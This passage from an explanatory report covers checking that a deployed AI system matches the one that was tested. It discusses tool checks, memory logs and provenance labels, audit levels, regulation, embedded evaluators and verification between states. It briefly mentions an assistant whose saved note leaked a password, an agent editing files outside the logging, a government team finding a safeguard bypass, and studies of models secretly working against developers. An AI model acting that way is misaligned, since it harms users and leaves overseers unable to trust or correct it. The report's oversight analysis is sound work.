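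Chen and colleagues propose testing the tool directly. When the company approves a tool, it records the tool's responses to a set of valid requests. Later, it resends a secret random selection of those requests and compares the new responses with the recorded ones, ignoring details such as timestamps. In one experiment, altered tools fed wrong data into 15 of an agent's 16 tasks, and the check reduced this to 9. The agent's task scores were the same either way, so they would not have revealed the problem.

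With 64 requests per tool, an exact comparison caught every altered tool whose changes the saved requests could reveal. Two altered tools always passed because none of the saved requests used the part that had changed. The check also can't detect a tool that returns the right answer while secretly copying the user's data. Some tools, such as one that makes payments, can't safely receive dozens of test requests unless the provider offers a practice version.

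### Snapshots and logs of memory

The company can treat the assistant's memory of a customer as another component. It hashes all the notes at a given moment, signs the hash and keeps a copy of the notes. With a snapshot from May, the engineer could reproduce the shop's faulty report months later, even if the assistant had since rewritten the note.

Snapshots take up storage and keep private material that a customer may later want deleted. Checking signatures would not have caught the shop's dangerous note, because its signature would have been valid. An operator could also restore an old snapshot and present it as current. The design in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) guards against this by numbering each memory entry with a trusted counter that can only go up.

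Snapshots miss whatever happens between them, so some designs keep an append-only log of every change. The system in *Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) records each of an agent's actions, along with hashes of its memory and tool definitions. After the shop's password leaked, such a log could show when the assistant saved the note and which other reports it wrote afterwards. The prototype added about 2.7 milliseconds to a simple task and 4.4 percent to the running time of a batch of tasks.

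Their proof assumes that every lasting change passes through the recorder. If the agent has a second password that lets it edit files directly, those edits leave no entry. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that a log under the operator's control can reveal tampering, but users still have to trust the operator. Publishing the log's hashes somewhere else makes it harder to alter old entries, but doesn't stop the operator from writing false ones.

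### Labels that record where information came from

An agent's memory mixes users' statements, web pages and the model's own guesses. To keep them apart, the agent's software can attach a source label to each item and pass the labels on to anything the model derives from it. In Maloyan and Namiot's design, an item made from inputs b₁ to bₙ has the label

L(new) = L(b₁) ∪ … ∪ L(bₙ)

where ∪ means that the new item gets every label that any input had. If the assistant summarizes an employee's message and a web page together, the summary has both labels. The company could let the assistant use that summary in an answer but require a person's approval before it sends an email based on it. CaMeL uses similar labels within one task, but labels on memories have to last for months.

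The simple rule tends to label too much. Once a web page enters the model's context, everything the model writes afterwards counts as partly derived from it. Soon most of the memory has the "web" label, and employees have to approve nearly every action.

Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *MemLineage*, try to be more selective. They sign each entry, but a signature shows only that the agent wrote it, not what the agent had read beforehand. Their software therefore estimates how strongly each source influenced a new entry, and passes the label on only if the estimate is above a threshold. In one of their simulations, the estimate starts at 0.9 and loses 30 percent at each further summary:

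0.9, 0.63, 0.44, 0.31, 0.22

With a threshold of 0.3, the label survives four rounds of summarizing and disappears at the fifth. A lower threshold would preserve it but would also restrict a larger number of harmless notes.

Labels can record more than a source. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) sketches a signed entry that can be traced to the user's request and the tool that produced the content. *Stored Is Not Supported* (He and Yu, 2026) adds a period of validity and traces notes to their origins, so that five summaries of one web page count as one source. Keeping a memory without its source can be worse than having no memory. *Always-On Agents* (2026) reports Kwon's finding that an agent becomes confidently wrong and impossible to correct if it keeps an outdated conclusion without its source.

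In the shop's case, a rule against outside sources would have made no difference, because the assistant wrote the note itself while helping an employee. An "employees only" label on the settings file could have stopped the report from going to a contractor, if the software had passed the label on and checked it before release.

The evidence for these designs comes from proofs and small tests:

| Proposal | What exists | What the tests covered |
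|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and Hou | A software library | Mostly scripted cases without a live model, plus six banking cases with one; under a millisecond per memory operation |
| Rhodes and Kang | A prototype on one machine | Running time, and whether the checker rejected altered records |
| He and Yu | A program that applies the rules | 24 hand-written cases; it let none of 19 unsupported statements through as fact and kept all 5 supported ones |
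| Maloyan and Namiot | A proof, and a program with 5 of the 10 necessary checkpoints | Whether the parts work as specified; the researchers have yet to measure how well it stops attacks |

The figures on changing registry entries and tool responses, by contrast, come from tools that people actually use.

### Resetting the agent

Restoring a tested memory every night would limit how far the assistant could drift. If the tested memory was empty, the 1,000-request result would apply again each morning. But customers would lose the notes that made the memory useful, and the assistant could still change during a long session.

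Resetting the memory also leaves other effects in place. The assistant may have copied the note into a file or scheduled a nightly job based on it. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) distinguishes stopping an event from recovering from it, and argues that a claim of recovery needs evidence about the state left behind. Deleting the shop's note would prevent another leak by the same route, but the contractor would still have a working password until the shop changed it. The company would also have to search for any notes the assistant had derived from the deleted one.

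A less drastic option is to inspect memories as the agent retrieves them. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that compares the people and facts in a request with those in the retrieved notes, and can remove risky notes before the model answers. It caught 97 to 98 percent of the failures caused by memory in their two simulated offices. By a rough calculation from their average scores, about half of its warnings were false, so users would often lose safe notes.

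### Giving evidence an expiry date

Because an agent keeps changing, its developer can put an end date on the test results. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) works through an example of an agent that writes code for products. The safety claim lasts three months and covers a stated model version, the surrounding software and a set of permissions. If any of these changes, the developer has to repeat the evaluation. Until it does, the agent can propose code but can't add it to the product.

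The right expiry period for a result is hard to choose. *Approved Too Late* (2026) examined approvals in five simulated systems that adjust themselves while running. After the same delay, between 5.3 and 48.4 percent of the approvals or refusals would have been different, depending on the system. The invented company could therefore let a result expire after 90 days, after 200 new notes or when a tool's hash changes, whichever comes first.

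Each expiry requires another round of tests, and customers may temporarily lose some functions. An expiry date also doesn't protect against a dangerous note that the assistant saves the day after a test. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) makes the more general point that recent data can still be invalid.

### Testing a range of states

The company could instead define a range of permitted states, test a sample of them and make a claim about the whole range. Engineers call such a range an *operational design domain*. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) gives the example of a hospital robot that may be able to move through a crowded corridor but not be permitted to at certain hours. The guarantees no longer apply if the robot runs outside the certified range.

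For the assistant, the range might be up to 500 notes, none older than 90 days, sessions of up to 50,000 tokens, and any combination of 20 reviewed skills. The skills alone allow about a million (2²⁰) combinations. Eight well-chosen combinations are enough to test every pair of skills with both on, both off, and each on without the other, but they could miss a fault that occurs only when three particular skills are on together.

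To sample memories, the company can replay conversations of different lengths, as Al-Tawaha and colleagues did, and stop the test requests from adding notes. It should include memories at the full 500 notes, because tests of smaller memories would not reveal a sudden collapse like the one at round 60. Many of the requests should concern things in the memory, since a question about the weather, for example, would never have retrieved the shop's note.

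If the company tries 100 requests on each of ten memories, the 1,000 tests aren't independent, because they cover only ten memories. If 1 percent of permitted memories contain a dangerous note, there is about a 90 percent chance that none of the ten has one. The company would need about 300 memories to be fairly sure of including one, and it would still have to send a request that brings up the note.

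The resulting claim holds only while the assistant's state stays within the range. Any request that arrives when the state is outside the range could get a harmful answer, so these requests raise the upper limit on the rate of harmful answers, just as an update that changes some answers does. If the limit is 0.3 percent inside the range and 1 percent of requests arrive outside it, the overall limit is about 1.3 percent.

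Software can easily enforce limits on the number and age of notes, the length of a session and the versions of tools. The company should list that software in the manifest and include its hash in the server's signed report. Customers could then confirm that the approved limits were in force without seeing anyone's notes.

Limits on meaning are much harder to enforce. A rule that no note may contain a password needs a classifier, which will sometimes be wrong, so the company would have to measure the classifier's error rate and count the notes it misses as states outside the range. Even a perfect classifier would have allowed the shop's note, because the note contained an instruction to print the file with the password, not the password itself.

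## What outside auditors and regulators can check today

Hashes, signed hardware reports and memory logs help outsiders only if the company lets them see the evidence. Most customers of large AI services see only the provider's documents and the answers to their own requests.

### The Silent Updates Scorecard

Abraham and Bucknall measured how much those documents reveal. Their Silent Updates Scorecard covers nine companies that serve their own models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. For each company, they answered 29 questions on topics such as version names, change logs, safety evaluations and the retirement of old models. Yes-or-no questions are worth one point each and some others are worth more, for a maximum score of 37.

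The average score was 16.4. OpenAI scored highest, with 23, and Meta lowest, with 8.

| What the company does | How many do it |
|---|---|
| Puts a version or date in its model names | 9 of 9 |
| Publishes safety results as figures | 7 of 9 |
| Compares the safety of successive versions | 6 of 9 |
| Documents how customers can request a fixed snapshot | 5 of 9 |
| Lists which snapshot each alias points to | 2 of 9 |
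| Reports changes that affect safety in its change log | 2 of 9 |
| Names the evaluated snapshot in its safety report | 1 of 9 (Anthropic, in part) |
| Ties its content policy to a model version | 0 of 9 |
| States which snapshot its chatbot is using | 0 of 7 with a chatbot |
| Lets an outsider confirm that the served system is the evaluated one | 0 of 9 |

Seven of the nine publish safety figures, so a lack of testing doesn't explain the last row. Their programming interfaces return a model name with each answer, but outsiders have to trust the company that the weights, prompt and classifier behind that name are the ones that were tested. Chatbots are even harder to trace. A regulator who sees one give a dangerous answer can't find out from public information which snapshot produced it, or whether businesses that pay to use the model get the same snapshot.

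Abraham and Bucknall also checked the documentation of seven hosting services against four questions. Six scored three out of four, and Fireworks AI scored two. Only Together AI discloses the numerical precision of each model it serves. Hosts also withdraw models on their own schedules. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on 20 April 2026, but Amazon's Bedrock listed it until 10 September, 143 days later.

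One person did all the scoring. A co-author checked whether the evidence, more than 270 entries, supported each score, but did not score the companies independently. Four companies document changes in the behaviour of existing versions according to the paper's text, but only three do according to its coded results. The paper also calls Cohere the top scorer, which is true only by percentage, because Cohere has no comparable chatbot and could earn at most 35 points.

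The zero in the last row is more reliable than the ranking, because a single counterexample would have overturned it and the researchers found none in current or archived documents. The total scores are less useful here, since a company could earn 36 points and still give outsiders no way to confirm which system it is running. All the scores measure public disclosure at a single point in time, so a company with a low score may keep excellent private records.

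### Contracts that restrict testing

Customers can still compare a service's current answers with saved ones, but their contract may forbid it. Cohere's terms prohibit benchmarking. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI restrict using their services to develop competing products, and Abraham and Bucknall think these restrictions could also cover benchmarking. Only three of the nine companies clearly permit benchmarking. Together AI, the only host that discloses precision, also bans it.

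A court might well decline to apply a competing-product clause to a customer who sends 25 prompts to find out whether a model has changed, because that customer isn't building a competitor. But a provider can close an account without going to court. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under such a clause, and benchmarking was among Anthropic's concerns, according to press reports. OpenAI is a competitor, so the case is weak evidence of how a provider would treat a university.

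Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal *safe harbour*, a rule that would protect researchers who test a service in good faith. To qualify, researchers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the provider within a fixed period. If they had to give this notice before testing, a dishonest provider would know which requests to treat differently.

### What each kind of access reveals

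In the earlier hypothetical example, a routing mistake sends a tenth of the company's users to an older model, on servers missing from the operator's records. An auditor's chance of finding this mistake depends on the access the company allows.

With the *public interface*, the auditor can study only the system's answers. If all the auditor's requests happen to go to the approved servers, nothing will look wrong. Even an auditor who reaches the older model may not notice, because closely related releases are the hardest to tell apart.

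An *auditor's interface* is a special account that may offer unreleased versions or let the auditor switch off the safety classifier. This is better for finding dangerous behaviour, but it can be worse for checking what users get, because the account may connect to its own servers.

The tested version may also differ from the release. When the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, its experts took six hours to find a general method of bypassing them. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed the fix. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the Institute could not properly test the final configuration. The public therefore has only OpenAI's account of the safeguards it released.

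With access to *staff and logs*, an auditor can compare the hashes on the invented company's servers with the manifest and ask engineers about recent changes. The auditor can also compare request totals. If 100,000 requests a day enter the service and the listed servers answer 90,000, some other system must be handling the remaining 10,000. The comparison would expose an honest mistake, but the company could falsify both totals.

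With *control of the hardware*, inspectors can enter the data centre without notice, count the machines, follow the network cables and require a signed report from each server. They could find unlisted servers even if the company's logs were false, unless the company keeps those servers in a building it hasn't declared.

#### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) divides audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). It stresses that its cost estimates are very uncertain. Its forecasts in the last column date from January 2026.

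| Level | What auditors get | Time and cost | When it could be ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | An auditor's interface and a few internal documents | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Already possible |
| AAL-2 | Also samples of logs, unredacted safety arguments and interviews across the company | Months; $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3 | Also the weights, continuous monitoring and the right to examine anything | Several years; several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
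| AAL-4 | Also hardware checks, unannounced inspections and several independent teams | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

AAL-2 is the first level at which auditors check that the system they examined is the one in use. At lower levels, they largely rely on what the company tells them. The proposed method at AAL-2 is a statistical signature of the model, which has the weaknesses of any test based on outputs. An auditor who can already see the logs would benefit from comparing hashes too. AAL-2 auditors assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them and that the parts they sample resemble the rest. An AAL-3 audit should uncover most concealment, and AAL-4 is meant to withstand a well-funded attempt to cheat.

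An accurate audit of one system can still give a false impression of the company. Brundage and colleagues describe developers that run many systems at once, including models fine-tuned for individual customers and internal tools with more permissions than the public product. Auditors tend to see the systems that behave best, and even their findings about those can become misleading within days or weeks.

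They therefore want every audit certificate to name the model version, the safeguards and the route by which users reach the system, and to define which changes are large enough to suspend the certificate. Aspects that change slowly, such as management, would get a thorough review once or twice a year. Each new release would trigger its own review, and software would monitor the interface continuously. Researchers haven't agreed on how large a change should suspend a certificate.

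At the end of 2025, practice fell well short of this. Most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users, and each assessment covered only a single point in time. Brundage and colleagues count among the first AAL-1 audits a review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks. Several of the paper's contributors work at METR and similar organizations, which would get more work if companies adopted the proposal.

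Companies also worry about leaks. One way to reduce the risk is to run the audit inside protected hardware, as the Attestable Audits prototype does. Anthropic and the AI Security Institute have tried this with OpenMined's software on NVIDIA H100 chips, but only on small systems that didn't serve the public.

### What regulators can demand

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024. Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a model if the documents aren't enough, or if the Office is investigating a systemic risk. The Commission can appoint outside experts and request access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code.

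An official could use those powers to check the deployed configuration by asking for server records and comparing them with a safety report. But the official has to start an inquiry first. The articles don't oblige a provider to give the public ongoing evidence, such as hardware reports. Abraham and Bucknall point out that current obligations apply mainly to the model, whereas many changes happen in the prompts, classifiers and routing around it.

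The case of xAI's Grok shows why regulators need to identify versions. In December 2025, reports emerged that Grok could generate sexualized images of minors. The European Commission opened proceedings under the Digital Services Act, and a group of US state attorneys general demanded corrections. Ristea and Mavroudis write that it remains unclear which version produced the images and which one contained the fix. A regulator in that position can't tell whether a test of the repaired system applies to the one users have. It can repeat the test on a fixed schedule, but this wastes money when the system hasn't changed, and any change made between tests goes unchecked until the next one.

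Under California's SB 53, a developer that breaks its own published safety framework risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation. If the framework doesn't promise that users will get the evaluated configuration, serving a different configuration probably wouldn't break it.

### What developers have promised

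In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside his company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. On 29 September both companies signed a White House accord with Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), the accord includes a commitment to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, but its steps are voluntary.

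Anthropic announced in October that it had given six METR researchers company laptops, office space and the internal tools that its own risk evaluators use. Anthropic staff can talk to them as they would to colleagues. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that the company can't block METR's publications, but it can remove customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Other evaluators have less freedom; SecureBio, a biosafety nonprofit, does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

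METR could probably use that access to compare the hashes on Anthropic's servers with those of the evaluated system. Publishing the result would reveal nothing about the architecture. The agreement covers risks, incidents and practices in general, so METR would have to decide to make the comparison.

Anthropic has also brought in the consulting firm Accenture and pays for its work. The two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

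OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations on 16 November 2026, which thezvi describes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

- Apollo Research will send six people for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.
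- Transluce will spend six weeks assessing the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

These assignments concern training, internal use and the tests themselves. None involves comparing the public version of ChatGPT with the system described in a safety report. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

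thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that this falls well short of Altman's promise, because the projects are brief and the evaluators can't read the company's internal messages. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed agree. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them told a different story in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026): they believe they lost their jobs over how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, employees who fear for their jobs are less likely to tell an auditor that a server is running the wrong model.

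### Verification between rival states

A company that deceives its auditor can be taken to court, but two governments that distrust each other have no such court, and either could use state resources to cheat. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how countries such as the United States and China could check each other's compliance with such agreements.

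One problem they considered is how to authenticate a model evaluation. Each side has to know that it is testing the right model, protect its own secrets and get a meaningful result. They suggested running the tests in a trusted execution environment with code that both sides have approved, then confirming that the deployed model uses the same code and weights. They expected simple versions of this soon but doubted that existing chips could withstand attacks by a determined state.

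That doubt now looks justified. The TEE.fail attack needs only cheap equipment and physical access to the server, and a government has that access in its own data centres. A Chinese inspector would also have to trust signing keys from American chip makers.

Testing one server isn't enough, because the other side could run more copies of the model elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart see promise in securing the weights so they can't leave a particular data centre, and then watching that building closely.

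Their estimates of readiness date from November 2024:

| Mechanism | Readiness | Use in checking a deployed model |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors who count chips and install cameras | Immediately, if governments allow it | Finds undeclared machines in known buildings, but not which model they run |
| Interviews and protection for whistleblowers | Strong precedents in other fields | An employee could reveal a secret change |
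| Limits on data entering and leaving a group of chips | Probably needs only minor changes to existing technology | Makes it slow to bring in another model |
| A tamper-resistant processor beside each AI chip | One design could take less than two years | Compares the chip's memory with what the operator declared |
| A data centre that both sides trust, for re-running declared work | Needs years of development | Confirms that the declared model produced certain outputs |

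Scher and Thiergart propose the data limits mainly to stop chips in different places from training a large model together. Such training requires the chips to exchange huge amounts of data, while sending text answers takes little bandwidth. The same limit would slow an attempt to swap in a different model. At one megabyte per second, a 140 GB model would take about 39 hours to load from outside. But a 200 MB adapter, which could change the model's behaviour, would arrive in about three minutes, and a second model might already be stored with the chips, where the limit wouldn't slow its loading.

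The mechanisms that need the least new technology can't identify a configuration by themselves. Scher and Thiergart still think it is feasible to verify many agreements, because physical access can often replace missing technology. An inspector who can watch operators load the weights and see the hashes computed relies less on the chip, though both governments would have to allow such visits.

### A checklist for the invented company

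Suppose a customer of the invented company reads that its assistant "passed a safety evaluation" and wants to know on 1 June whether that result applies to the service in use. This version of the assistant has no memory. The company has put its prompt and classifier inside the trusted execution environment and published the approved hash in its test report.

| Question | Evidence | Date | What would void it |
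|---|---|---|---|
| Which configuration did the testers examine? | A signed manifest; web search is marked as not pinned | 8 February | A hash that changed during testing, or a missing component |
| What did they find? | No harmful answers to 1,000 requests, so a rate below about 0.3 percent | 9–12 February | Grading errors, near-identical requests, new attacks or a different mix of users |
| How did the company build the model? | Signed statements from the base developer, the contractor and the company | January | A false statement, such as the contractor hiding that a model wrote the data |
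| What are the servers running? | A hardware report that matches the hash in the test report | Signed 1 June; describes what loaded on 1 March | A restart with other files, a change in memory or a stolen signing key |
| Do this customer's requests reach those servers? | The customer's software encrypts each request for a server it has checked | 1 June, for that session | Use of another product or route without the check |
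| Do the answers still look the same? | Ten answers to each of 25 prompts, with no significant difference from those saved in February | 31 May | A later change, or signs that the company recognized the test |
| What has changed since the evaluation? | A change log with no entry for any listed component | Up to 1 June | An unrecorded change, or a recorded one without its own assessment |
| Who checked the records? | An outside auditor compared server hashes and request totals on site | 18–22 May | Hidden business ties, or parts of the service the auditor couldn't see |

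With public information alone, customers of most of the nine companies in the Scorecard could fill in only the rows on test results and answers, and perhaps part of the change log.

Suppose the invented company goes ahead with the higher classifier threshold on 20 June. The next hardware report won't match the test report, so the customer can no longer rely on the clean result. The statements about how the company built the model still hold. After the company grades the saved drafts that the new threshold lets through, it can sign a new manifest and publish a new claim dated 20 June, with the higher limit of about 0.8 percent. The customer then has to decide whether that limit is acceptable.
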